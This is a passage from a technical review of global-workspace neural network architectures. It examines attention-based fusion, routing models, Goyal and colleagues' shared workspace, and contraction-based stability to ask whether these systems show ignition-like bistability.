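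Maytié and colleagues also removed either the images or the attributes after training. GW-PPO and GW-Dreamer stayed above the 75% mark, while the performance of agents without a workspace collapsed. But the researchers had set the fusion weights by hand to 1 for the remaining input and 0 for the missing one, and the other agents had no equivalent setting. The result is therefore good evidence that either module's vector can stand in for the other, but not that the workspace can select between them.

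With constant weights there is no threshold or amplification, since the tanh can only shrink what the weights let through. Content can persist without any observation, however, because in an imagined episode the predicted workspace vector feeds back into the world model. A GRU can in principle be bistable, but the training objective discourages this here, because two shapes that start one pixel apart should still be one pixel apart after the same moves. Accurate prediction therefore requires a loop gain of about one, as accurate cycle-consistency does, and the result is closer to a buffer that can simulate movement than to an ignited state.

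### Learning the weights

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues replace the hand-set weights with attention. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. Blend all the modules' vectors with equal weights, which gives a provisional workspace state z₀.
2. Multiply z₀ by a learned matrix Q to get a query, and each module's vector g_i by a learned matrix K to get its key. All modules share the same K.
3. Score each module by the dot product of its key with the query, and turn the scores into weights α_i with a softmax.
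4. Blend again with the new weights: z = tanh(Σ α_i g_i).

A module that loses this contest still affects the workspace. Suppose that for one component of the workspace vector, the image input gives a value of 0.8 and the text input gives −0.6, and that attention weights the image by 0.9 and the text by 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66, which the tanh reduces to 0.58. The image alone, with a weight of 1, would have given tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.66, so the text lowers the result by about 13%.

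An input with a small weight can still dominate the fused value if its own value is large enough. If corruption changed the text's value from −0.6 to −10, its contribution would be −1, which is larger in magnitude than the image's 0.72, and the fused value would be −0.27.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues train the parts in stages to find out how much attention alone contributes. They first train the workspace on clean data with random fusion weights, then freeze it and train classifiers on its output, again with clean data. Finally, they corrupt the inputs, leaving one module clean in each example, and train only Q and K.

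The workspace attention is compared with two existing methods, GMU and DynMM, both trained end to end on the corrupted data. GMU learns a gate for each feature, and DynMM chooses among several ways of combining the inputs, softly during training and with a hard choice when tested. All three had trouble when trained at one level of corruption and tested at another, but the workspace attention did better than the others at most of the unfamiliar levels. On Simple Shapes it trained only 4,544 parameters on the corrupted data, against 92,578 for DynMM and 113,340 for GMU. This reduction applies only to that stage. On MM-IMDb, where the task is to predict a film's genres from its poster and synopsis, the full workspace system has 7.98 million trainable parameters, more than GMU or DynMM.

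Attention trained on one classification task also helped just as much on tasks it had not seen. When one of three modules was always noisy during training but could be the clean one at test time, accuracy fell by less than five percent. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues attribute this kind of transfer partly to the shared key matrix, since a rule learned for one module's vectors applies to any other module's.

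On clean MM-IMDb data, replacing random weights with learned attention raised macro-F1 (performance averaged over genres) from 60.4 to 65.3 with the stronger pretrained encoders and from 50.0 to 53.5 with the weaker ones. Equal weights would have been a harder baseline and would have shown more clearly what the learned attention adds.

The attention turns a corrupted module down continuously, with no threshold at which it shuts the module out, because every step in its formula is continuous. Bertin-Johannet and colleagues report that the scores of corrupted modules fall as corruption rises, with a correlation of −0.64 on Simple Shapes and −0.29 on MM-IMDb. The second correlation is weak, since a linear relation with corruption accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The correlations alone can't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. The mechanism also starts from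 equal weights on every input and runs once, so no state persists and earlier inputs don't affect the weights.

### Running the attention in a loop

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues note that their mechanism could run repeatedly, but leave that to future work. Running it repeatedly would change the answer to the ignition question, because each blend would help set the weights of the next.

A simplified case shows what could happen. Take two modules whose workspace vectors are perpendicular and of length one, let each score be β times the dot product of the module's vector with the current blend, and ignore the tanh. If the first module's weight is α, the two scores are βα and β(1 − α), and the next weight is

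α_next = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2α − 1)))

With β = 4, this is exactly the self-exciting unit with no outside input, so it is bistable. Bistability requires the loop gain at the watershed, β/2, to exceed 1, so β must be above 2. Restoring the tanh lowers the gain at β = 4 from 2 to about 1.6, which is still above 1.

If the first module's vector is 10% longer than the second's, with β still at 4, a single pass from equal weights gives the first module a weight of 0.60. Further passes raise it to 0.79, 0.95 and 0.99, almost excluding the second module. But if the loop starts with the second module already holding 0.9 of the weight, the first falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and stays near zero, even though its vector is longer. This history dependence appears only if the loop starts from the workspace's previous state, so the published version would have to stop resetting its weights for each input to show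 it.

Even then, only the selection would sustain itself, because the workspace content is a weighted sum of what the modules are supplying at that moment. If the picture disappears, its vector drops out of the sum, however large its weight. To keep the content as well, the system would need a path from the workspace back into itself or into the modules.

Nobody has reported what value of β training produces. Training on heavy corruption rewards near-total suppression of the noisy module, which would tend to raise β, so a bistable loop seems quite possible.

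### Routing content through repeated steps

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, by Hugo Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), describes a model with the feedback path that the attention model lacks, so the workspace's content at one step helps determine its content at the next.

The task is to add two numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The system has an input module that receives the right-hand number only at the first step, an increment module that adds one to whatever the workspace holds, and an output module. The router, a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), takes the left-hand number as input. At each of 20 steps, it produces three softmax gates that control which module the system uses: g_V for input, g_O for the increment and g_D for output.

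To compute 3 + 2, the router should open the input gate to put 2 in the workspace, open the increment gate three times to raise it to 5, and then open the output gate. The training loss averages the error over all 20 steps, which rewards an early answer.

In the simpler version, each number is a vector of ten entries with a 1 in the position of the digit, and the increment module is a hand-written rule that shifts the 1 by one place. Only the router is trained, and it found the right sequence for every combination of numbers, reaching 100% accuracy.

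The harder version uses handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its encoders and decoders are trained with the same four losses as the vision-language system, and its workspace has ten dimensions. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen trained the increment module by supplying the correct gate sequence, then froze it and trained the router. The system reached 90.0% accuracy, but after giving its answer, this router often kept incrementing, and the workspace drifted into states that decode to meaningless images. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen expect better-tuned training settings to fix this.

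They also tested whether the system could add numbers it had not practised, for example by training it to add numbers from 1 to 7 and then asking it to add 9. They compared the simpler version with an LSTM and a Transformer, neither of which had modules or a workspace, after tuning the training settings of all three with the same search. The workspace model did significantly better in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and adding 8.

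The workspace model seems to have generalised better because it counted: the time it took to reach a confident answer grew in proportion to the number it had to add. The internal states of the other two networks hardly changed over the 20 steps, which suggests that they recalled answers instead of working them out. But the workspace model started with a perfect increment module, while the other two had to learn addition from examples. The experiment therefore shows that learning to route a given operation generalises better than learning the whole task, but it does not show a general advantage over Transformers.

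### Whether the routing model could be bistable

For the simpler version, the equations settle the question of whether the workspace itself could be bistable. The workspace state w at each step is

w(t) = g_V V(t) + g_O O(t) + g_D D(t)

where V(t) is the visual input, O(t) is the increment module's result from g_O w(t − 1), and D(t) is g_D w(t − 1). The gates for increment and output therefore each apply twice. Let P be the rule that shifts the digit by one. Since V is zero after the first step, this becomes

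w(t) = g_O² P w(t − 1) + g_D² w(t − 1)

This is linear in w, and the gates do not depend on w because the router does not take the workspace as input. The shift moves the digit without amplifying it, so under the same gates the difference between two states can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow. Bistability needs a region where differences grow, so this workspace cannot be bistable. With the output gate fully open, it is a perfect buffer and would hold a mixture of a half-strength 3 and a half-strength 4 indefinitely.

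The content fades when the gates are not fully open. If the increment gate is at 0.99 for nine steps, the correct digit keeps about 83% of its strength, and at 0.9 it keeps 15%. The system therefore passes the persistence and history tests as a buffer does. Two runs with different starting digits hold different contents long after the digits are no longer presented. The system also has no entry threshold. A digit presented at half strength enters at half strength, and no later step restores it.

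The MNIST version is different because its networks are nonlinear. With only the output gate open, the workspace content passes through the digit decoder d_D and back through the digit encoder e_D, so w(t) = e_D(d_D(w(t − 1))). The digit module has only ten labels. It is trained to give every image of a 3 the same label, and the encoder maps that label to a single workspace vector. A pass through the module should therefore pull all the 3s together, which means the loop gain there is below one. But 3s and 4s must stay apart, so the gain must exceed one somewhere between them. The self-exciting unit has the same pattern, but with two stable states rather than up to ten.

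The earlier argument that cycle-consistency gives a loop gain of one does not rule this out, because it applied to directions that lead through familiar inputs, and there are none between the label for 3 and the label for 4. If this reasoning is right, sorting inputs into categories could produce multiple stable states without anyone designing them. This would be full ignition only if the blank workspace were also stable, so that a faint digit died away instead of turning into the nearest number.

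Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen report accuracy, gate sequences and the similarity of internal states over time, but no search for fixed points and no test for hysteresis. Such a test would be easy to run on the trained model. One could hold the output gate open by hand, start the workspace from mixtures of two digits in different proportions, and see whether each run settles on one digit or stays mixed. The router's LSTM could also have stable states of its own, and changing the left-hand number partway through a run would help to reveal them.

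*A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations* describes a related spiking-neuron model in which information selected for the workspace can persist and go to particular processors, while unselected information has only a limited effect. This difference is closer to the neuronal theory's contrast between conscious and unconscious processing than anything in the four trained systems.

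The trained router's gating schedule depends only on the left-hand number, so it is the same whether the workspace holds nonsense or the right answer. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest extending the router to open gates based on the contents of the workspace and modules, as the roadmap envisaged. Content could then hold open the gate that keeps it in the workspace, and the workspace's loop would become nonlinear, even with the hand-written modules.

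## The attention-based shared workspace of Goyal and colleagues

The modules in the Toulouse systems are trained on their own tasks before a workspace connects them. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), put the workspace inside a single network and train everything together. They wanted an alternative to pairwise attention, which compares every element of a network with every other. This takes about n² comparisons for n elements, and they argue that pairwise exchanges may never produce a coherent overall state. If the elements instead write to m shared slots and read back from them, about 2nm comparisons are enough. For 100 elements and 8 slots, that means 1,600 comparisons instead of 10,000.

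The versions differ in what counts as a specialist. In the recurrent version, RIMs (recurrent independent mechanisms), each specialist is a small recurrent network with its own weights and state. In TIMs, a Transformer variant, the specialists are equal blocks of the network's hidden state. In the plain Transformer version, they are the positions of the input, such as the patches of an image. These are specialists only in a loose sense, since all patches pass through the same weights and differ only in content. Most comparisons between workspaces and ordinary attention use the plain Transformer version.

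### One stage of the algorithm

The network repeats a single procedure, which Goyal and colleagues call a stage. At the start of a stage there are specialists with states h_1 to h_n, and a memory matrix M whose rows are the workspace's slots. In the recurrent version, the stage has four steps:

1. Each specialist forms a query from its state and uses it to attend to the current input. This gives it a score and a vector a_k of relevant information. Under top-k selection, the k specialists with the highest scores update their states using a_k, and the others keep the states they had.
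2. Each slot forms a query and attends to the winners' vectors and to the existing slots. The result is a candidate for the new memory, C = softmax((M W_q)(R W_k)ᵀ / √d) R W_v. Here R stacks the rows of M on top of the winners' vectors, the W matrices are learned, and d is the length of a key.
3. A gate merges the candidate C with the old memory.
4. Every specialist, including those that lost the competition, forms a new query and attends to the slots. It adds what it reads to its state, so h_k becomes h_k + Σ_j s_kj v_j, where v_j is slot j's value vector and s_kj is a softmax weight.

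Under soft competition, all the specialists write, each in proportion to a softmax score. Top-k selection limits which specialists can write, but the slots still use a softmax to blend those it admits. Suppose a slot's own content scores 1, specialists A, B and C score 2, 1.5 and 1.4, and the same scores decide who may write. Under soft competition the four weights are 0.15, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.22. With k = 2, C is excluded and the other three weights become 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. If C's score then rises from 1.4 to 1.6, it replaces B and its weight jumps from 0 to 0.33. Entry is therefore abrupt, but C still shares the slot with A and the slot's old content.

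### The gate on the memory

The appendix of the paper gives the gate. Let X be an average of the specialists' inputs, after a learned projection that sets negative values to zero. Then

G = X + tanh(M_old)

I = s(G W_I)

F = s(G W_F)

M_new = I × tanh(C) + F × M_old

where s is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and the last line multiplies element by element. I is the input gate, which sets how much of the candidate to add. F is the forget gate, and despite its name a value near one preserves the old memory.

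In a simple buffer, the weights on the old and new values add up to one, so the content cannot grow beyond the values written to it. In the workspace of Goyal and colleagues, the gates I and F are separate, and both can be close to one. When the candidate resembles what the slot already holds, the two terms add up and amplify the stored value. The gates also depend on the slot's content through tanh(M_old), so growth can depend on whether that content is already strong.

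Goyal and colleagues took the gate from *Relational recurrent neural networks* (2018), in which Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues designed it to improve a network's memory. Their relational memory core is a set of slots that attend to one another and to each new input, with a gate like an LSTM's. In one test, the network received a sequence of vectors and had to identify the one nth farthest from a reference vector. The relational memory core reached 91% accuracy, while an LSTM and another memory-equipped network stayed below 30%.

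Santoro and colleagues also looked at the attention weights during this task. Before the reference vector arrived, the network tended to put inputs into one or two slots. Afterwards, all the slots attended mainly to those that held the reference. So what the memory contains can reorganise its attention quite sharply. They caution that even one round of attention can spread information across slots, which makes it hard to say what any one slot holds. They also did not vary the strength of the reference, so we can't tell whether the change had a threshold.

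### Time steps and layers

In the recurrent versions, a stage is one time step, such as one frame of a video. In the Transformer versions, it is one layer, and the memory passes from each layer to the next. The number of updates therefore varies widely between experiments.

| Experiment | Specialists | One stage | Stages | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangles | Image patches | A layer | 4 | 8 |
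| Sort-of-CLEVR | Image patches and a question | A layer | 4 | 8 |
| CATER | Groups of video frames | A layer | 6 | 8 |
| MultiMNIST and WikiText-103 | Blocks of the hidden state | A layer | 4 | 2 |
| Bouncing balls with RIMs | Small recurrent networks | A video frame | 45 | 2 to 8 |

In the simulated cortex of Dehaene and Changeux, activity had to travel up and return before ignition, and the self-exciting unit needed five steps at an input of 0.2. A four-layer Transformer has only four updates. The workspace also does not simply settle over these updates, because its broadcasts change the patches from layer to layer.

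### Tracking, physics and games

CATER is a set of videos in which objects move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The network has to say which of the 36 cells contains a target object, the "snitch", in the last frame. Goyal and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Correct cell first (%) | Correct cell in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with self-attention | 70.83 ± 0.44 | 87.8 ± 0.08 |
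| Workspace, soft competition | 71.33 ± 0.34 | 88.3 ± 0.05 |
| Workspace, top-k (k = 5) | 71.07 ± 0.04 | 88.6 ± 0.49 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the workspace versions outperform self-attention. On the first measure the gains are 0.5 and 0.24 points, about the size of the variation between runs, so the result shows at most a small advantage. The experiment is also a weak test of limited capacity, because each video reaches the Transformer as a sequence of only ten inputs, while the workspace has eight slots and top-k selection admits half the inputs.

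The bouncing-balls experiment tests capacity more directly. The network receives frames of colliding balls and predicts the next frame. Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to SCOFF, their earlier model that keeps a separate state for each object and updates it with rules selected from a shared set. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, to score how well the model assigned different balls to different states.

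| Model | ARI | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| SCOFF alone | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| With 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| With 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| With 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| With 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| With 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With five or eight slots, the model separates the balls far better than SCOFF alone and makes less than half the error, but with two slots it does worse than with no workspace. Goyal and colleagues emphasise the fall at ten slots, which they take as support for a channel of limited bandwidth. However, a fall from 0.891 to 0.351 between eight and ten slots is surprisingly steep if the only cause is a looser bottleneck. It could be partly a training problem, though the table alone isn't enough to tell.

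A second experiment with bouncing balls used RIMs as the specialists. The network received ten true frames and then predicted the next 35 from its own output. The workspace version had lower error, averaged over five random seeds, than an LSTM, RIMs with their usual communication, and the relational memory core. Its advantage was larger at the 45th frame than at the 30th.

Goyal and colleagues trained RIMs with ten specialists on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, then on one of twelve others for another 10 million, which gives 36 pairs of games. They divided the score of the workspace version by that of ordinary RIMs. The median ratio was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second, and the means were 1.16 and 1.15. They attribute the gains to better transfer to the second game and less disruption of the first. But the advantage is about the same on both games, so the workspace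 version could equally be learning somewhat better in general.

These results suggest that a workspace can improve coordination, most clearly in scenes with several interacting objects. Reruns by other groups have had more mixed results.

### Reruns by other groups

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SDMTR*, reran the top-k workspace as a baseline for their own model, which adds a long-term memory. Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2025), in *Associative Transformer*, reran it under the name "Coordination".

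| Task and rerun | Ordinary Transformer | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangles, Zeng and colleagues | 89.84% | 96.71% |
| Equilateral triangles, Sun and colleagues | 99.47% | 91.66% |
| Sort-of-CLEVR, relational questions, Sun and colleagues | 51.75% | 73.43% |
| Sort-of-CLEVR, other questions, Sun and colleagues | 98.80% | 96.31% |
| CIFAR-10 images, Sun and colleagues | 79.53% | 75.31% |
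| CIFAR-100 images, Sun and colleagues | 53.19% | 43.90% |

The triangle task asks whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle. The two reruns disagree about which architecture is better at it. In the rerun by Sun and colleagues, the smallest ordinary Transformer has 14.9 million parameters, while the workspace model has 2.2 million. Sun and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, while Goyal and colleagues trained for 200 on this task. So the disagreement may be due more to the set-ups than to the workspace.

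The gain on relational questions is more robust. Each Sort-of-CLEVR image shows six coloured shapes, and the questions are about either one shape or relations between shapes, such as which shape is closest to the red one. Even the largest Transformer that Sun and colleagues tested, with 85.7 million parameters, answered only 63.35% of the relational questions correctly. Goyal and colleagues had also found that the workspace learned faster and was more accurate on these questions.

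### Soft competition against top-k

On CATER, soft competition had slightly higher top-1 accuracy and top-k competition had slightly higher top-5 accuracy, but both differences are too small to mean much. On WikiText-103, a language-modelling task on Wikipedia text, top-k competition that admitted two of four blocks did best.

The clearest comparison comes from Zeng and colleagues, who switched their model between the two rules while keeping its size and memory the same. With eight slots, the results were:

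| Rule | Questions about one object | Questions about two | Questions about three | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 99.40% | 84.17% | 63.49% | 98.14% |
| Top-k, k = 7 | 99.35% | 82.07% | 66.13% | 98.09% |
| Soft | 99.15% | 78.34% | 61.16% | 97.25% |

Top-k improved results by almost six points on questions about two objects but hardly at all on questions about one. The best k was larger for questions about three objects, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that these questions require more information in the workspace. When Sun and colleagues replaced the top-k bottleneck in their own model with dense pairwise attention, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.34% to 75.40%, but this replacement changed more than the competition rule.

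If these comparisons hold up, excluding the losers completely helps on some tasks. That supports sparse selection, but it isn't evidence for ignition, because a top-k winner's place is not self-sustaining.

### How many slots

Zeng and colleagues also tried workspaces with 6, 8 and 10 slots, which scored 79.62%, 84.17% and 80.08% respectively on questions about two objects. They relate the peak to George Miller's rule that people can handle seven items, give or take two, but also suggest that a larger memory is harder to stabilise during training. The comparison is hard to interpret because the size of the long-term memory changed along with the number of slots, as did k in the ten-slot version.

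Together with the bouncing-ball results, this suggests that the best workspace for these tasks is small but has room for several items. These results don't establish an exact number of slots, and the Associative Transformer uses 32 for most tasks and 128 for pictures of pets. Limiting the number of slots also doesn't make entry all-or-none, because each slot can hold a blend of inputs.

### Erasing the memory between layers

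Earlier layers could influence later ones through the memory, the specialists' own states, or both. To see whether the memory matters, Goyal and colleagues reset the workspace at the start of every layer and trained the network on Sort-of-CLEVR, where it learned significantly more slowly. They also replaced the workspace with a second round of self-attention in each layer, and performance clearly dropped. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come just from more rounds of communication.

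In a related change, Zeng and colleagues gave each layer of their model its own memory. Accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.19% on questions about two objects, even though the network for the questions had grown from 2.54 million parameters to 10.16 million, and from 98.14% to 95.27% on triangles. This changes the weights as well as the persistence of the memory, so it isolates the effect of persistence less well than resetting the memory does.

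Both experiments show that carrying content from one stage to the next is useful, but a plain buffer would do that too. Finding out whether the gate can do more requires following its update rule when no input arrives.

### One slot with no input

Take a workspace with one slot that holds a single number m, and let no specialist write to it. The slot can attend only to itself, so its softmax weight is one and the candidate is a m, where a is a learned weight. The input average X is zero. Suppose for simplicity that both gates have the same learned weight g, so I and F are both s(g tanh m). The whole update becomes

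m_next = s(g tanh m) (tanh(a m) + m)

The weight g sets how much the slot's own content opens the gates. With g = 0, both gates stay half open and m_next is the average of m and tanh(a m). If a = 0.8, the magnitude of tanh(0.8m) is at most 0.8|m|, so the activity shrinks by at least a tenth at every step and decays toward zero from any starting value.

With g = 2 and a = 0.8, strong content opens the gates that preserve it. Near zero the loop gain is 0.9, because tanh m is small and the gates are about half open. At m = 0.113 the loss and the reinforcement balance. Below this value activity fades to zero, and above it activity grows until m reaches 7.39. Both gates are then at s(2) = 0.881, and m stops changing because 0.881 × (1 + 7.39) = 7.39. The loop gain at this upper state is 0.88, so the state is stable, although a disturbance takes some time to fade.

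The fixed points other than zero satisfy

g tanh m = ln(m / tanh(a m))

which shows how much self-opening the gate needs. For a = 0.8, the equation has no solution until g reaches about 0.52. Above that it has two positive solutions, one a watershed and the other a stable active state. The slot is then bistable. If g is 2, a brief write that leaves the slot at 0.2 will eventually produce the same activity as one that leaves it at 3.

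The printed rule therefore permits bistability for some learned weights. It meets the four criteria set out for the self-exciting unit: there is a threshold at 0.113, feedback amplifies the content, the active state outlasts the input, and the slot's present state depends on its past. Goyal and colleagues did not look for these properties. They report accuracy, error and attention patterns, and nobody has published the weights needed to determine whether a trained workspace is bistable.

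If a is greater than 1, the gain at zero, (1 + a)/2, is also greater than 1. The resting state is then unstable, and even the smallest activity grows. Such a workspace sustains its content but can't reject a weak input.

### Which version of the rule

The result also depends on details that differ between versions of the rule. Santoro and colleagues' published formula has an extra bias inside the forget gate that Goyal and colleagues' formula lacks. In *relational_rnn_models.py*, a third-party version of the relational memory code, this bias starts at 1 and is trainable. Zeng and colleagues also set it to 1, and they use one set of weights for both gates, as the one-slot equation does.

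With that bias, the forget gate of an empty slot sits at s(1) = 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the loop gain at zero becomes 0.73 + a/2. At a = 0.8 this is 1.13, so the slot no longer has a stable resting state, the threshold disappears, and noise can ignite the workspace. Bistability with a true resting state requires a below about 0.54. With a = 0.4 and g = 2, for example, the threshold is about 0.12 and the active state is about 18.6. Goyal and colleagues write that they use the gate that Santoro's group proposed, so their trained models may have had the bias even though the printed formula omits it.

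Normalisation would also weaken any threshold on the strength of the content. Santoro and colleagues found that their memory worked best when the network normalised each slot's vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before the gate. After this step, two slots whose vectors differ in size but point in the same direction can produce nearly equal candidates. There could still be a threshold on the direction of the content, for example between two interpretations of the same image.

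The main text of the paper by Goyal and colleagues has a simpler write step, in which the slots attend only to the specialists and not to themselves. This removes the direct loop from a slot to itself, so the term tanh(a m) drops out of the one-slot case. With the gate, the update becomes m_next = s(g tanh m) m, and the content always fades because s is always less than one. At g = 2, a strong value loses 12% per step. Without the gate, each write replaces the content altogether.

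The workspace could still have an indirect loop. The specialists add what they read from the workspace to their own states and can write it back at a later stage, so in a recurrent version content could survive by travelling from slot to specialist and back. This is closer to the neuronal theory than the direct loop is, because in the simulated cortex the connections back down to the lower levels kept the assembly active. An experimenter could separate the two loops by cutting the broadcast. If the content remained, the slot would be sustaining it without the specialists.

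### Too few layers to settle

Even with weights that make it bistable, the one-slot workspace changes slowly near its threshold. With g = 2 and a = 0.8, the gain at the threshold is about 1.1. Starting values of 0.10 and 0.13, on either side of the threshold, become 0.095 and 0.139 after four steps. A four-layer Transformer would stop there, and the relation between input and output would look smooth. With more steps, the first value would fall towards zero and the second would climb to 7.39. A slot that starts at 0.2 needs ten steps to reach 0.93 and sixteen to pass half its final value.

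Different weights can speed this up only so much. If r stands for tanh(a m)/m, the gain at any positive fixed point of the one-slot equation is at most

1 + r ln(1/r) / (1 + r)

This never exceeds 1.28, whatever values training gives to g and a. Four layers could therefore enlarge a small difference near the threshold by a factor of at most 2.7, and six layers by at most 4.4. Separate weights for the two gates, or interactions among many components, might produce a sharper transition, so this limit applies only to the simple case. But the simple case shows that a Transformer could contain the right feedback without ever displaying its effect.

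Adding layers did not help in the one experiment that bears on this. Sun and colleagues ran the shared workspace with four layers and with eight, using the same weights in every layer, so the eight-layer version repeated the same update twice as many times. Accuracy fell from 91.66% to 86.28% on triangles and from 75.31% to 74.50% on CIFAR-10. There is no sign that the workspace was moving towards a useful stable state and needed more time to reach it, although accuracy is only indirect evidence about dynamics and deeper networks are harder to train.

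The Associative Transformer raises the same question. Its tokens (vectors for pieces of the input) retrieve content from the workspace through a Hopfield network, a kind of memory in which each stored pattern is an attractor. With two perpendicular stored patterns of length one, the first pattern's share of the state follows the same equation as the looped version of the Toulouse group's attention, so the retrieval is bistable when β, the inverse temperature of the softmax, is above 2. At β = 4, a share that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.69, then 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, and settles at 0.98. Sun and colleagues run a single step, to save computation during training, so in this example the share would stop at 0.69 and the token would still be a mixture. A single step of this kind is ordinary softmax attention, without the repeated updates that would bring the state to an attractor.

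The Associative Transformer's shared memory also differs from a workspace in the theory's sense. During training, each update keeps 90% of the old content and adds 10% of the new. The memory is then frozen for testing, so the network can read from it when processing a test image but cannot write to it. It therefore holds patterns learned over many images and doesn't broadcast the content of the current one.

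### Whether the model has dynamics

Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) write in *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* that Goyal's model "does not have any dynamics" and so leaves questions about recurrent modular networks unanswered. Their remark is about the Transformer version, and it fits the usual view of a Transformer, which processes each input in one pass and starts the next with a fresh memory. Strictly, though, Goyal's baseline Transformer shares its weights across layers, and so does the workspace model that Sun and colleagues call Coordination. A network that applies the same update to a memory four times is a dynamical system, though one that runs very briefly.

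The remark is wrong as a description of the whole paper. Goyal and colleagues attach the workspace to three recurrent architectures, RIMs, SCOFF and BRIMs. In the bouncing-balls task, the memory and the specialists' states evolve together over 45 frames, and for the last 35 the network runs on its own predictions. These versions have dynamics, but the paper does not analyze them, so Ennis and colleagues are right that the questions remain open.

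Training may not produce the bistability that the rule permits. The gates of an LSTM or a GRU can also hold information for a long time in principle, and *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) tested how well they do so in practice. Recurrent networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time and then named the digit. With no delay, the GRU scored 98.8% and the LSTM 96.5%. When 300 black pixels followed each image, their accuracy fell to about 11%, roughly chance. Two cells designed to be capable of bistability scored 97.6% and 96.1% after the delay. The experiment covers one task and one training budget, but it is a reason not to assume that a gated memory has learned stable states just because its equations allow them. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) supports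 the same caution, reporting large gains from preparing networks to have more reachable stable states before training.

There is a standard way to look for such states in a trained network. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the procedure, which goes back to work by Sussillo and Barak. One holds the input x constant and searches for states h that the update F leaves almost unchanged, by minimising

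q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

The derivative of F at each such state then gives the gain in every direction, which shows whether the state is an attractor. For a recurrent workspace, h would have to include the specialists' states as well as the slots, since the content might be circulating between them. A blank frame would be a natural input.

Finding one attractor near the blank state and another that carried content would show that the workspace is bistable. The experimenter could then write content at increasing strengths to locate the threshold, and repeat the search with the broadcast disconnected to see which loop caused the bistability. If all starting points instead converged to one state, the workspace would forget its starting state under that input. Ennis and colleagues require this kind of convergence in the recurrent workspace they build.

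## A workspace of recurrent networks designed to be stable

Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine approach the workspace from control theory, the engineering study of systems with feedback. Ignition needs a loop in which activity grows, which engineers consider a hazard because the growth may never stop. They therefore connect recurrent networks through a central one and prove that the whole system is stable if the connections are weaker than a certain limit. This form of stability is strong enough to rule out ignition as well.

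### Networks around a hub

The model has p recurrent networks. Network 0 is the workspace, and the other p − 1 are the modules. Each has a state vector x_i that changes continuously in time:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + W_i φ(x_i) + u_i(t) + Σ_j L_ij ψ(x_j)

The term −x_i makes activity decay when nothing sustains it. W_i holds network i's internal weights, u_i is its outside input, and L_ij carries signals from network j to network i. The functions φ and ψ are nonlinearities such as tanh. The design is a workspace because L_ij is zero unless i or j is 0, so the modules can affect one another only through network 0.

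All the model's modules write to the workspace at once, through weights that do not depend on the content, and the workspace receives the sum. The model has no softmax or top-k selection. The capacity limit is the number of units in network 0.

### What contraction requires

*Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Distributed Systems* defines a system as contracting if the effects of its initial conditions and of any temporary disturbance decay exponentially. If δ is the difference between two nearby trajectories under the same input, its squared length changes at the rate 2 δᵀJδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the update rule. If δᵀJδ is at most −c|δ|² in every state, the difference shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), so the system is contracting with rate c.

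A more general definition measures distance with a metric, a matrix M that weights some directions more than others. A system can be contracting in one metric even if the ordinary distance between its trajectories grows for a while.

Two stable systems can become unstable when joined. For example, two linear units that each decay at rate 1, but excite each other with strength 1.5, grow together as e^(0.5t). Contraction is useful to engineers because it comes with rules for joining systems without losing stability, and Ennis and colleagues add a rule for the hub layout.

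### Deriving the bound

Suppose that each network on its own contracts at rate λ in Euclidean distance, that no connection matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor ℓ (a bound on its spectral norm), and that the slope of ψ lies between 0 and g. Two elementary inequalities are enough to prove the result, though Ennis and colleagues use a theorem about block matrices. Let r_0 be the size of the difference between two trajectories in the workspace, and r_1 to r_(p−1) its size in each module.

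1. The networks' own dynamics contribute at most −λ(r_0² + R²) to δᵀJδ, where R² = r_1² + ... + r_(p−1)².
2. The workspace and module i have a connection in each direction, and each connection contributes at most gℓ r_0 r_i. Together, the connections contribute at most 2gℓ r_0 (r_1 + ... + r_(p−1)).
3. The sum in brackets is at most √(p−1) R, and 2 r_0 R is at most r_0² + R². The connections therefore contribute at most gℓ√(p−1) (r_0² + R²).

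Adding these gives a contraction rate of at least λ − gℓ√(p−1), which is positive when

ℓ < λ / (g √(p−1))

With λ = g = 1, connections can have strength up to 0.5 in a system of 5 networks and up to 0.25 in a system of 17. Ennis and colleagues write the condition with "at most" instead of "less than", but at exact equality the argument guarantees only that differences cannot grow, not that they shrink. *Notes on stable learning with piecewise-linear basis functions* (Lohmiller, Gassert and Slotine, 2018) calls this semi-contraction, and a perfect memory buffer is an example.

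Following a disturbance round the loop explains the square root. The disturbance leaves the workspace, reaches each module multiplied by at most gℓ/λ, and returns through another connection of the same strength. With p − 1 modules returning it, the loop gain is at most (p−1)(gℓ/λ)², and the bound requires this to be less than one.

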